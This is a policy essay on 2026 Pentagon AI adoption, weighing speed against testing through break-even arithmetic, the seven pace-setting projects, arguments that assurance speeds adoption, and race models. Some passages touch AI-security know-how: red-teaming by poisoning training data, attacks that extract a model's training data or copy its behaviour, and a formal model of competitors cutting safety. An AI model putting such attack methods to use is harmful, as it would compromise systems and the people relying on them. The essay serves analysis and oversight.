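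Hegseth's sentence on testing is ambiguous. He told officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Read literally, a blocker to testing is something that prevents testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, and removing it would help testers. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes testing itself look like one of the inhibiting policies. His speech three days later did not resolve the ambiguity. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he said the Pentagon would treat barriers to the same activities as "operational risks" and was "blowing up these barriers". A program manager in a hurry would probably conclude that testing is one of the barriers to remove.

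The Board cannot waive a law, so the operational tests required by law for major weapons programs still apply. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, also reminds program managers that Congress set binding provisions in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. But much AI software falls outside the major weapons programs, and the Pentagon's own rules probably account for most of the testing it gets.

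It was right to drop some of those rules. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the memorandum, call the removal of non-statutory barriers necessary and long overdue. Contractors' incentives will change too. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight told its clients to expect the Pentagon to choose suppliers partly on how often they update their models, and to expect less time for testing and authorization.

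### A break-even for testing

Hegseth's claim that one risk outweighs the other compares two quantities, so simple arithmetic can show what it depends on. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose testing takes *m* months. In each month there is a chance *h* that troops need the capability, and *B* is the loss if they need it and don't have it. The expected cost of waiting is *m* × *h* × *B*. Without testing, the system has a chance *p1* of failing seriously in service. With testing, the chance falls to *p0*. If *L* is the loss from such a failure, testing saves (*p1* − *p0*) × *L* on average. Testing first is the better choice when

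(*p1* − *p0*) × *L* > *m* × *h* × *B*.

*B* and *L* can be in any unit, such as lives or dollars, as long as both use the same one. In every row of the table, *B* is 100, and testing takes six months and cuts the chance of failure by five percentage points.

| Situation | *h* | *L* | Cost of delay | Saving from testing | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Peacetime, limited failure | 1% | 100 | 6 | 5 | Field now |
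| Peacetime, severe failure | 1% | 1,000 | 6 | 50 | Test first |
| War under way, severe failure | 100% | 1,000 | 600 | 50 | Field now |
| War under way, extreme failure | 100% | 100,000 | 600 | 5,000 | Test first |

In the peacetime cases, Hegseth is right that delay is the greater risk as long as *L* is below 120. The case for speed is strongest in the wartime rows, which assume that troops suffer the loss again each month they go without the tool. A commander under drone attack has good reason to accept a tool that a peacetime tester would reject. But even in wartime, a large enough potential failure makes delay the better choice. The size of the worst possible failure matters more than any general preference for speed or caution.

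The same arithmetic shows when to stop testing. In the peacetime cases, each extra month counts as a loss of 1, so another month of testing is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of failure by more than one percentage point when *L* is 100, or by more than a tenth of a point when *L* is 1,000. Testers who have stopped finding serious faults should release the system.

Averages can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose testing does nothing about ordinary errors but removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster with a loss of 100,000. Testing then reduces the expected loss by 100, many times the peacetime loss from waiting. A program office that looked only at common faults would still conclude that the tests were useless.

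The calculation slightly favors testing because it assumes that an emergency will come. A tool that troops use only in an emergency can fail only then, so the saving from testing should be smaller if an emergency may never come. If the chance of an emergency is 1 percent a month, the chance of at least one in ten years of service is about 70 percent. The savings in the peacetime rows then fall to 3.5 and 35, but the choices stay the same.

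The model also leaves out learning, which is the best counterargument for advocates of speed. If users find faults that testers miss, early fielding may lower the chance of failure faster than another six months of tests would. Whether early fielding is worthwhile again depends on *L*. Starting with one unit, or with a tool that only makes suggestions, reduces *L* and so allows an earlier start.

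There is a good argument for updating models quickly. If a new model makes fewer mistakes than last year's, delay prolongs the use of a worse system. Hegseth justified the 30-day target partly by observing that models are becoming "more robust every day". But a model can improve on average and get worse at the task one unit relies on, and nobody will know without testing it on that task.

All of this is an argument against a single deadline. Hegseth set the same 30-day target for a chatbot that drafts memos and for models that might support "kill chain execution", his phrase for carrying out a strike. *L* could differ by a factor of thousands between those two uses.

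### A lead that nobody has measured

Advocates of speed do not estimate any of these quantities. Neither the public summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy nor the 2026 memorandum gives a figure for the harm from a month's delay, and the memorandum does not estimate the harm from a failed system either. Hegseth may be right that slowness is the greater risk, but he asserted this without estimating either risk.

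Advocates of faster adoption disagree about who is ahead. In 2021 Chaillan thought China had already won. In 2026 Hegseth wrote that the United States "must build on its lead", and Stanley told Congress that the US armed forces "excel at adoption and fielding". Stanley saw the Chinese threat mainly in energy and computing power, citing estimates of $150 billion to $300 billion in state investment in recent decades. Either position can give a country reasons to hurry, but the reasons differ. A country that is behind on adoption may gain by accepting faults to catch up, while one that is ahead has more time to find the faults first, at least until its lead shrinks.

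The pace of commercial AI also weakens the claim that a military can't regain a lost lead. Hegseth rejected models that are "months or years old" because better ones keep arriving. If so, the advantage from fielding any one model first also lasts only months, and a military that skips one release can adopt the next. The experience Mattis had in mind might last, but troops can gain much of it in exercises and limited trials, before anyone relies on the tool in combat.

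### The seven projects

Hegseth meant the pace-setting projects to prove that the new approach worked. He ordered the units that would adopt each project to demonstrate it within six months, by July 9, 2026. In August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

Their second claim is too strong. Stanley had told Congress in May that all seven projects were under way. On June 25, two weeks before the deadline, the Department of War announced the launch of a project for battle management and targeting in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Officials promised "rigorous testing" and said that commanders would make every decision, but they reported no demonstration results.

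The drone project, Swarm Forge, held its first event on January 8, the day before Hegseth signed the memorandum that started its timetable. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), troops in Florida launched four drones, some carrying explosives, at inflatable tanks. One operator commanded all four. When DefenseScoop asked, an official did not specify whether or how the drones had used AI. The CDAO then chose 25 companies for a second event in June, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026). Lockheed Martin has since said that it demonstrated its swarm software there.

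| Project | Purpose | Public evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI | Live demonstration in January, second event in June |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and targeting | Launch announcement in June, no results |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat simulation | Description in Stanley's testimony, no results |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons faster | Brief mention in Stanley's testimony, no results |
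| Project Grant | Using AI to make deterrence more active | Brief mention in Stanley's testimony, no results |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all staff | 1.7 million users by July |
| Enterprise Agents | A guide to building AI agents for office work | No separate results |

GenAI.mil is the clearest success by Hegseth's measure of use. It grew from about 1.2 million users in the spring to 1.7 million in July (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), out of roughly three million military and civilian staff. With that many users, the Pentagon cannot have missed the deadline for every project in any ordinary sense. But the number of users does not show that their work improved, and Hegseth had also asked for measures of mission impact.

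The Pentagon does not appear to have published any later results by early December 2026, including demonstration results for the full set of projects or the deployment-speed figures that Hegseth ordered. In November it renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

A missed deadline is weak evidence on whether delay is dangerous, but better evidence on how to reduce delay. These projects had the Secretary's backing, priority for money and a board to remove obstacles, so if they still ran late, testing rules were probably not the only thing slowing the Pentagon down. The cause could have been contracts, data access or the work of fitting new software to old networks. It could also have been tests that found real faults, in which case the delay had some value.

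## The case that assurance speeds adoption

Between 2021 and 2024, Pentagon policy assumed that troops and commanders don't use tools they don't trust, so an untested tool may arrive early and then go unused. Advocates of speed, by contrast, count a month of testing as a month's delay. If the Pentagon's view is right, testing and ethics lead people to rely on a tool sooner, and much of the conflict between speed and assurance disappears.

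### Flournoy's report and the Commission

In *Building Trust through Testing*, an October 2020 report from the advisory firm WestExec, Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz argued that a robust test system would raise trust in learning systems and so speed their deployment. Flournoy and Haines had held senior national security posts under President Obama. This account of their argument comes from a summary of the same title by CSET, the Georgetown University research center that hosted a discussion of the report.

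Many of their reforms concerned organization and money. A team reporting to the Deputy Secretary's office would draw members from across the military, work mainly on testing research, and assess particular models. Congress would give the Pentagon more flexible authority to buy test tools and studies from companies, according to CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively on AI*, a reprinted FedScoop story. The three also wanted a framework that matched testing to risk. In CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, an account of the launch, Flournoy called for red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system as an enemy would, for example by poisoning its training data.

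Flournoy did not think the existing test system suited AI. Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the JAIC, said at the same event that some people in the Pentagon feared testing would become a "bottleneck". So the claim that assurance speeds adoption was about a rebuilt test system rather than the one the Pentagon then had. Haines left open whether officials could meet high standards "in a way that actually promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it".

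The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI policy, took up the argument in its final report in March 2021. The Commission urged the country to move quickly, calling for it to spend $32 billion a year on AI innovation by 2026 and warning that the United States was not organizing to win the AI race, according to *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations*, a notice from HFES, a society of human factors researchers. But the Commission also devoted a whole chapter to confidence in AI systems, which it summarized in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*.

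The Commission reasoned that AI systems that routinely fail, or behave unpredictably with serious consequences, will lose the support of commanders, operators, the public and Congress, which funds them. The argument is plausible, but it applies only to failures people know about. Nobody stops using a system because of faults that haven't appeared yet, which are the ones testers most need to find.

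For the Pentagon, the Commission recommended a test framework built around continuous testing, test tools that every part of the department could use, and new or updated ranges that would combine real exercises, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, to provide and regularly update standards and metrics. It recommended that every military service have a full-time, senior Responsible AI lead. The Commission found that only the Pentagon had a dedicated lead at the time, and that people in similar roles at other security agencies were mostly part-time volunteers.

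### From Hicks's memorandum to the pathway

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks turned much of this into policy two months later. In the Department of Defense memorandum on Responsible AI, she set out six "tenets":

| Tenet | What Hicks asked for |
|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight and accountability, both across the department and in each part of it |
| Warfighter trust | Training, and a test framework with real-time monitoring, confidence metrics and user feedback |
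| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and guidance based on systems engineering and risk management |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI written into all applicable AI requirements |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with allies, companies and universities, and shared international norms |
| Workforce | Recruitment, training and retention of people who understand Responsible AI |

The "confidence metrics" are numbers a system attaches to its own outputs. If software marks a hundred objects as trucks with 90 percent confidence, about ninety of them should be trucks, and an operator who knows the numbers are accurate can check the doubtful cases by hand. Requirements validation probably does more for assurance than confidence metrics do, because a program can fail a test against a written requirement much more easily than a test of "trust".

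Hicks wrote twice in this memorandum of accelerating adoption, both times meaning the adoption of Responsible AI. She did not argue that Responsible AI would speed the adoption of AI. Her reasons for adopting Responsible AI were stronger military capabilities, the confidence of troops and the public, American values, and partnerships abroad.

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, released in June 2022, introduced the claim that Responsible AI would speed adoption. According to GAO, the reasoning was that it would overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy." The document set goals, lines of effort and estimated timelines for each of the six tenets, with 64 lines of effort in all.

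The CDAO was to write guidance and policy for the whole department, while the military services and agencies carried out the lines of effort assigned to them. One line of effort required each service and agency to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead. CDAO officials told GAO that this was among the first the department completed. The leads were then to report exemplary uses of AI, good practices, failure modes and ways to reduce risk, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022).

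The reports on failure modes could save the most time. If the Army learns that a vehicle detector stops working in snow, the Marine Corps should be able to learn that from a report rather than by buying the same detector. But the leads work for the organizations whose failures they report, and it is easier for them to report successes.

### How testing could save time

Involving testers early in a project saves time. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, recommends testing how people and machines work together while developers are still settling the system's design and the plan for its use, to avoid "costly rework". If a team discovers in its second month that its training photographs contain no snow, it can take some that do. In the twentieth month, it would also have to retrain the model, repeat its tests and perhaps rewrite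 the manual.

Weapons programs have told GAO that problems discovered in testing contributed to their delays. Those faults existed before testing revealed them, so the delays don't show that testing itself slows programs. GAO concluded that the Pentagon could deliver capabilities faster if testers took a proactive role instead of reacting to finished designs.

Program managers have a reason to resist early testing. GAO's *Best Practices*, a 2000 review, found that failing a key test could endanger a program's support and funding, which set managers and testers against each other. A manager in that position will want the first serious test as late as possible. Early testing saves time only if a program can fail an early test without losing its funding.

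*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls for common test ranges and common instruments for observing how systems behave. It also recommends tracking versions of data as carefully as versions of code, so that engineers can rerun old tests whenever either changes. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (2025) argues that a lack of agile test environments slows the Pentagon's adoption of AI. It proposes testing AI tools on the military's existing cyber training range and sharing the results to speed approval.

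That diagnosis fits a 2023 National Academies study for the Air Force, which found that the service had integrated little AI and was adopting it slowly. A shortage of money, data or engineers would also fit those findings.

Approvals should then come sooner, because the approving official already has evidence to work from. But there are limits to reusing that evidence. Razin and Alexander (2024) point out in *Developing AI Trust* that a system's trustworthiness depends on the task and the setting, and that testers, operators and regulators need different kinds of evidence. For example, an official may learn very little from a desert exercise about how the same software would perform at sea.

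Training also speeds adoption by teaching operators where a system works and where it doesn't. Razin and Alexander recommend starting with small or low-risk tasks, practicing in simulation and handing over functions one at a time. The gradual handover also guards against what they call "contagion", in which one function fails and users lose faith in others that work.

A little arithmetic shows when all this adds up to faster adoption. Suppose extra testing takes *t* months. It saves *r* months of rework, *a* months of waiting for approval and *u* months in which units would have left the tool unused. Troops start relying on the tool sooner when

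*r* + *a* + *u* > *t*.

In a hypothetical case, three months of extra testing might save two months of rework, one month of waiting and one month of disuse (*u*), so the tool comes into use a month earlier. If troops were eager to use it without the extra testing, *u* is zero and the gain disappears.

Commercial chatbots probably don't meet this condition. Staff adopted GenAI.mil so quickly that hesitancy was hardly the main obstacle, and the companies that build the models do most of the rework themselves. More testing would probably have delayed the service, so its advocates would have had to argue that it prevented enough harm to justify the delay.

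### Trust and justified trust

Razin and Alexander distinguish trust, which is a state of mind, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Alexander worked for the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and Razin for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government. They define trusting a system as giving it power over some of your goals, in the belief that you could not have achieved those goals better on your own. That belief can be wrong. Trust is "calibrated" when people rely on a system only as far as its trustworthiness warrants.

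The Commission uses "justified confidence" in a similar sense. It took the term from an international engineering standard, under which people need stronger grounds for confidence the more heavily they depend on a system.

| | Operators rely on the system | Operators don't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough for the task | Effective use | Wasted capability |
| Not good enough for the task | Overtrust and possible accidents | Sensible caution |

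Adoption figures count everyone who relies on a system, even if the system is bad. An official who wants only to raise those figures can improve either the system or its reputation, and improving its reputation is usually cheaper. Razin and Alexander warn that contractors have an interest in maximizing trust, and they advise the Pentagon not to design systems for that purpose.

The Defense Department's leaders did not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. In the 2021 memorandum, Hicks asked for systems that were both "trusted and trustworthy". But in a statement that year, quoted by Razin and Alexander, she said operators "must come to trust the outputs of AI systems", without adding that the outputs should be right. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway made trust among troops, leaders and the public its desired end state, to be produced by the ethical principles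 rather than by publicity. Trust is still an odd thing to aim at directly, because some systems should not be trusted at all.

### What makes people rely on machines

Reasonable evidence shows that people reject tools that perform badly. Razin and Alexander cite a 2004 paper by Lee and See, which found that users will not begin to trust a system that performs below a threshold of 70 to 85 percent, depending on the task. This supports the Pentagon's view up to a point. But a tool that is wrong 15 percent of the time could meet that threshold, and that error rate would be unacceptable in a target identifier. A safety engineer would set a much stricter test than whether users are willing to try a system.

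People who trust a machine can be slow to stop trusting it. Razin and Alexander describe experiments in which robots guided people out of buildings during simulated emergencies that the participants found believable. The participants followed the robots even after watching them make mistakes that would have caused serious injury or death in a real emergency.

The Patriot air defense missile is the most relevant military case, although it used conventional automation rather than machine learning. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The Army and its main contractor still praised the system's record in that war. Patriot also had a history of close calls with friendly aircraft. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, tests against aircraft consisted of a few live intercepts, tens of tracking passes and hundreds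 of simulated flight paths, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war.

Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had time to see that the tracks were not missiles and to stop the engagements, but the Army had trained them to trust the system. Razin and Alexander also say that many other factors contributed, and that removing any one of them would have prevented the deaths.

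The Army had no trouble getting Patriot adopted. Crews relied on it because of its reputation and their training, so the lack of assurance led to deaths but did not slow adoption. Better testing might well have made crews rely on it less.

Razin and Alexander use Tesla as a civilian example of overtrust, noting that its cars account for 91 percent of crashes related to self-driving features. That share is weak evidence by itself because it does not adjust for how many cars with such features each company has on the road.

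Even a high approval rate among trained operators is hard to interpret. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) considers software that keeps reassigning tasks as units' status changes. Officers approve more of its recommendations as it becomes more reliable, but also as approving becomes a habit. When they approve nearly everything, the software is in effect making the decisions. The paper recommends recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

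The evidence that ethics speeds adoption is thinner than the evidence about performance. Razin and Alexander think fairness may matter to the public, but they found its effect on operators' trust unclear. Explanations of how a system works can overload operators or make them doubt a good system. They can also reassure people too easily, since the appearance of transparency alone sometimes raises trust. Ethics may still help adoption by maintaining support from companies, allies and Congress. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had shown the damage that losing a supplier could do.

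A direct test of the Pentagon's claim would compare how soon units adopted thoroughly tested tools and similar tools with less testing. According to GAO, the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, which might be enough for this comparison. Researchers would have to account for funding, because well-funded programs can afford both better testing and more help for their users. Razin and Alexander's review explains why people trust machines, but it does not establish that assured systems reached troops faster.

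### When a test should stop a system

Officials who defend testing on the ground that it speeds adoption can't use that argument when testing causes delay. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division faced this problem. CDAO officials told GAO that the division's task was to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, while also streamlining policy barriers. A tester there who found a serious fault just before a launch would have had to ask an office charged with speeding adoption to delay it.

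Responsible AI had referred to applying ethical principles. According to GAO, Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy "clarified" that it meant using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, so the term now also covered removing a supplier's restrictions.

It would be unfair to blame the trust argument for that, because a Secretary who thought slowness was the greater danger could just as easily have set aside Hicks's other reasons for Responsible AI, including values and civil liberties. The trust argument also reaches people who would ignore ethical arguments. In October 2026, GAO was still telling Congress that the Pentagon should develop AI responsibly so that troops could "quickly and confidently adopt it".

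A more serious weakness is that the argument does not account for systems that should not enter service. Testing may speed up good systems and stop bad ones. Both results are useful, but an office that measures adoption would count only the first as a success. Hicks's memorandum required testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, but it did not specify who could refuse to deploy a system, or on what evidence.

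The Commission came closer to an answer. It told officials to ask how much confidence in a machine is enough in the circumstances, and they may conclude that they need more than they have. It also proposed policies that would let individuals raise concerns and a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk systems. The review could keep an unfit system out of service only if reviewers had the authority to reject it, and using that authority would sometimes slow adoption.

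## The case that urgency weakens assurance

Critics of military haste doubt that reviewers will often use their authority once leaders believe a rival is close behind. They claim that competition tempts each side to cut testing, that fast fielding makes a military depend on a tool before anyone knows its faults, and that the language of "AI safety", as AI companies use it, can displace stricter standards that safety engineers already had. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

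### Why a race might cut testing

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, published *Technology Roulette* (2018) through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, shortly before the Pentagon approved its first AI strategy. He accepted the reasons for seeking technological superiority over adversaries, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. A stronger military deters attacks but cannot deter accidents, which Danzig expected complex, opaque and novel systems to produce. New technology also spreads, often to countries that spend less on safety. He concluded that American progress toward superiority would raise the risk of losing control of such systems, though he admitted that nobody could reliably estimate it.

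Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, made a similar argument about AI in *Killer Apps* (2019), two months after the Pentagon released the summary of its strategy. He saw the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, as the real danger because it would lead every country to rush out unsafe systems.

Leaders who believe they are in an AI arms race may cut tests even if there is no race. Scharre (2021) did not think there was one. He noted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that one standard definition requires military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year, while Pentagon spending on AI research in fiscal 2020 was about $5 billion, or 0.7 percent of its budget.

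His best evidence comes from the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Its developers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift, but ran only 33 under schedule pressure. In April 2000 an Osprey entered that state and crashed, killing 19 service members. The program manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case shows that urgency can lead to less testing, but it doesn't show that rivalry with another country does, because the deadline came from the budget.

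Scharre also used the F-35 fighter to show that a slow bureaucracy can still rush steps that are critical to safety. The Pentagon took 25 years to get the aircraft from initial concept to first operational deployment, yet put it into production before its first test flight.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition could have this effect. They had in mind a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, and the rules of their model are short:

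- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Each team's score is *c* − *s*. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

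Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is the added chance of disaster, but the team causes that disaster only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, at

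*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

In the formula, more competitors raise the danger. As *n* grows, each team is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the risk it would create by winning, while its gain from cutting corners stays the same.

If all teams can see each other's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it must keep its precautions light enough that the runner-up has no reason to undercut them. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by *e*, so a team with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions.

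With *μ* set at 2, which makes differences in capability worth up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
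| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing more about a rival doesn't always increase risk. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed the model to a contest between two states for a military technology and added luck, so that the stronger state is only more likely to win. They found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly decides the race. Otherwise public knowledge tends to reduce risk, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. Ignorance about a rival added to the hurry in the Manhattan Project. They recalled that fear of a German atomic bomb drove the project, and that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail.

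Military adoption differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model in ways that mostly weaken the pressure to cut safety. It has no finish line, so a navy that gets a mine-detecting tool second still has the tool. Reliability is also part of a weapon's performance, so the only trade-off is the time and money that testing takes. Militaries can learn from accidents and correct their systems, whereas teams in the model choose their safety level only once. Even a state that is behind may hold back. In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

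Military AI differs from the original model in two other ways that suggest more danger. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but every country that fields a bad military system can have an accident with it. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts all teams equally, which gives even a reckless team some reason for care, whereas when a targeting tool marks the wrong building, the people killed are usually another country's civilians. The model therefore helps show which conditions add pressure, but its percentages are not estimates for military AI.

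### Dependence before the faults are known

Danzig's argument about dependence holds even without a race. He pointed to insecure computer networks as proof that once a military depends on a technology, restoring control is "exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible". Designers therefore have to build in ways to limit and recover from failure at the start. He did not think a human operator could make up for missing safeguards, warning in Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) that by the time a decision reaches the operator it is probably too late.

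Software often stays in use after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. CSET's *AI Accidents* suggests that the flawed models of 2020 could last for decades, like COBOL, a programming language from 1960 that airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still use.

The Maven Smart System, the targeting and planning platform that grew out of Project Maven, is the clearest military example. By September 2026 all US combatant commands used it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and its use was spreading to logistics, supply chains and budget data. Tech Brew reported that identifying targets took about 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and apparently about 20 in Iran. If that is roughly right, a commander who found a serious fault in Maven could not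 simply go back to the old method, because the old systems and most of the people would be gone.

Commercial AI models add faults that the military did not create and may not be able to fix. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) described attacks that extract a model's training data or copy its behavior using only its answers to queries, and argued that the military might have to keep its AI systems entirely separate from commercial models. On May 1, 2026, as Kane and Chaudhry recount, the Pentagon instead went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. DefenseScoop reported that Stanley, the head of the CDAO, counted authorizations to operate among the "bureaucratic roadblocks" his office was clearing for such models. He may have meant quicker approvals, not weaker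 ones, but authorization is one of the few points at which someone can refuse a system before people rely on it.

A June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security AI made assurance one of its four pillars and also called for new models to be deployed within a month. Kane and Chaudhry observe that the memorandum set a deadline for deployment but did not fund assurance or make any office responsible for it.

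The military depends less on any one model than on Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon barred the company and recruited others, including OpenAI, to replace it. Having more suppliers makes it easier to drop a bad model, but each replacement changes the behavior of a platform that thousands of people already use, and testers have to start again.

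### Old standards under new names

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups have kept the words of safety engineering while changing what the words require. Khlaaf is a safety engineer, and both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

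In the older practice, society first decides how much risk it will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then turn such limits into targets for particular equipment. In one common four-level scheme, a protective system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest level at most once in ten. A safety case then sets out the evidence that a specific system, in a specific setting, meets its target.

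Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target, when a safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target someone else has set. They also object that AI companies use "red-teaming" to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful, rather than staging attacks as in cybersecurity. Such prompting can find faults, but it does not measure how often the model will fail in a command post. Khlaaf and West compare general AI benchmarks to certifying a "generic" vehicle, which aviation authorities would never do.

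Pentagon officials who see "safety case" or "red-teaming" in a supplier's documents may wrongly assume that the product meets military standards. Under one such standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers must eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and judge the remaining risk against defined acceptable levels. Khlaaf and West's main Pentagon example is Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI. They say it evaluated models' general capabilities instead of starting from traditional safety practice, and was then replaced by a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

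Khlaaf and West's warning about vocabulary is sound. Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum is a later example: it weighed delay against "imperfect alignment", where a safety engineer would have asked about the chance of striking the wrong target. The evidence that the new vocabulary has lowered a Pentagon standard is weaker. Task Force Lima may have chosen a weaker method, but Khlaaf and West do not identify an American weapon or targeting tool that passed the new kind of evaluation and would have failed the old one. Officials in a hurry could also skip a hazard analysis without any influence from AI companies.

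Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the JAIC, disagrees in part. In *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he worried that people sometimes hold machines to a standard of perfection that humans don't meet. He wanted data comparing humans alone, machines alone and the two together. That comparison is necessary for deciding whether to replace an existing process, but it cannot determine how many wrongful deaths are acceptable.

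### What the Iran campaign can and cannot show

The 2026 campaign against Iran is the largest public test of how AI affects the tempo of war. Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. Klare reports that commanders could use Claude within Maven to list targets by type and rank them by importance, and that after a strike the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

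The best-known figure is about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but sources disagree about what it counts. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude and Maven to "generate and prioritize" that many. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the same newspaper as saying that US forces struck 1,000 targets, thanks in part to AI. The second claim is much weaker because planners could have chosen many of those targets before the war. The total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, is similarly unclear because the Pentagon has not specified how many of them AI found first.

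Even which model was used is uncertain. Most accounts name Claude, but IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that a senior military official credited Grok, a model from Musk's company, with a role in 2,000 strikes over 96 hours. The Pentagon uses several models, so both could be true, but outsiders cannot tell what each model did.

Public evidence about evaluation before combat consists mostly of opposing statements. Shanahan said he was "not convinced" that frontier models were being independently assessed before their use in combat, and he would have preferred a period of experiments first. Stanley said his office was diligently testing its algorithms, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, but neither man gave test results. Steven Feldstein, a Carnegie Endowment scholar on the same panel as Shanahan, said he did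 not know the rate of targeting errors in Iran. He cited reports of about 10 percent for Israeli systems in Gaza, but that figure can't be used to estimate the rate for a different platform in a different war.

On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile struck a girls' school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence records did not reflect the change. Shanahan thought people had missed the error in an existing target database and that AI was probably not the root cause. Officials told the New York Times much the same. Other reports blame overreliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

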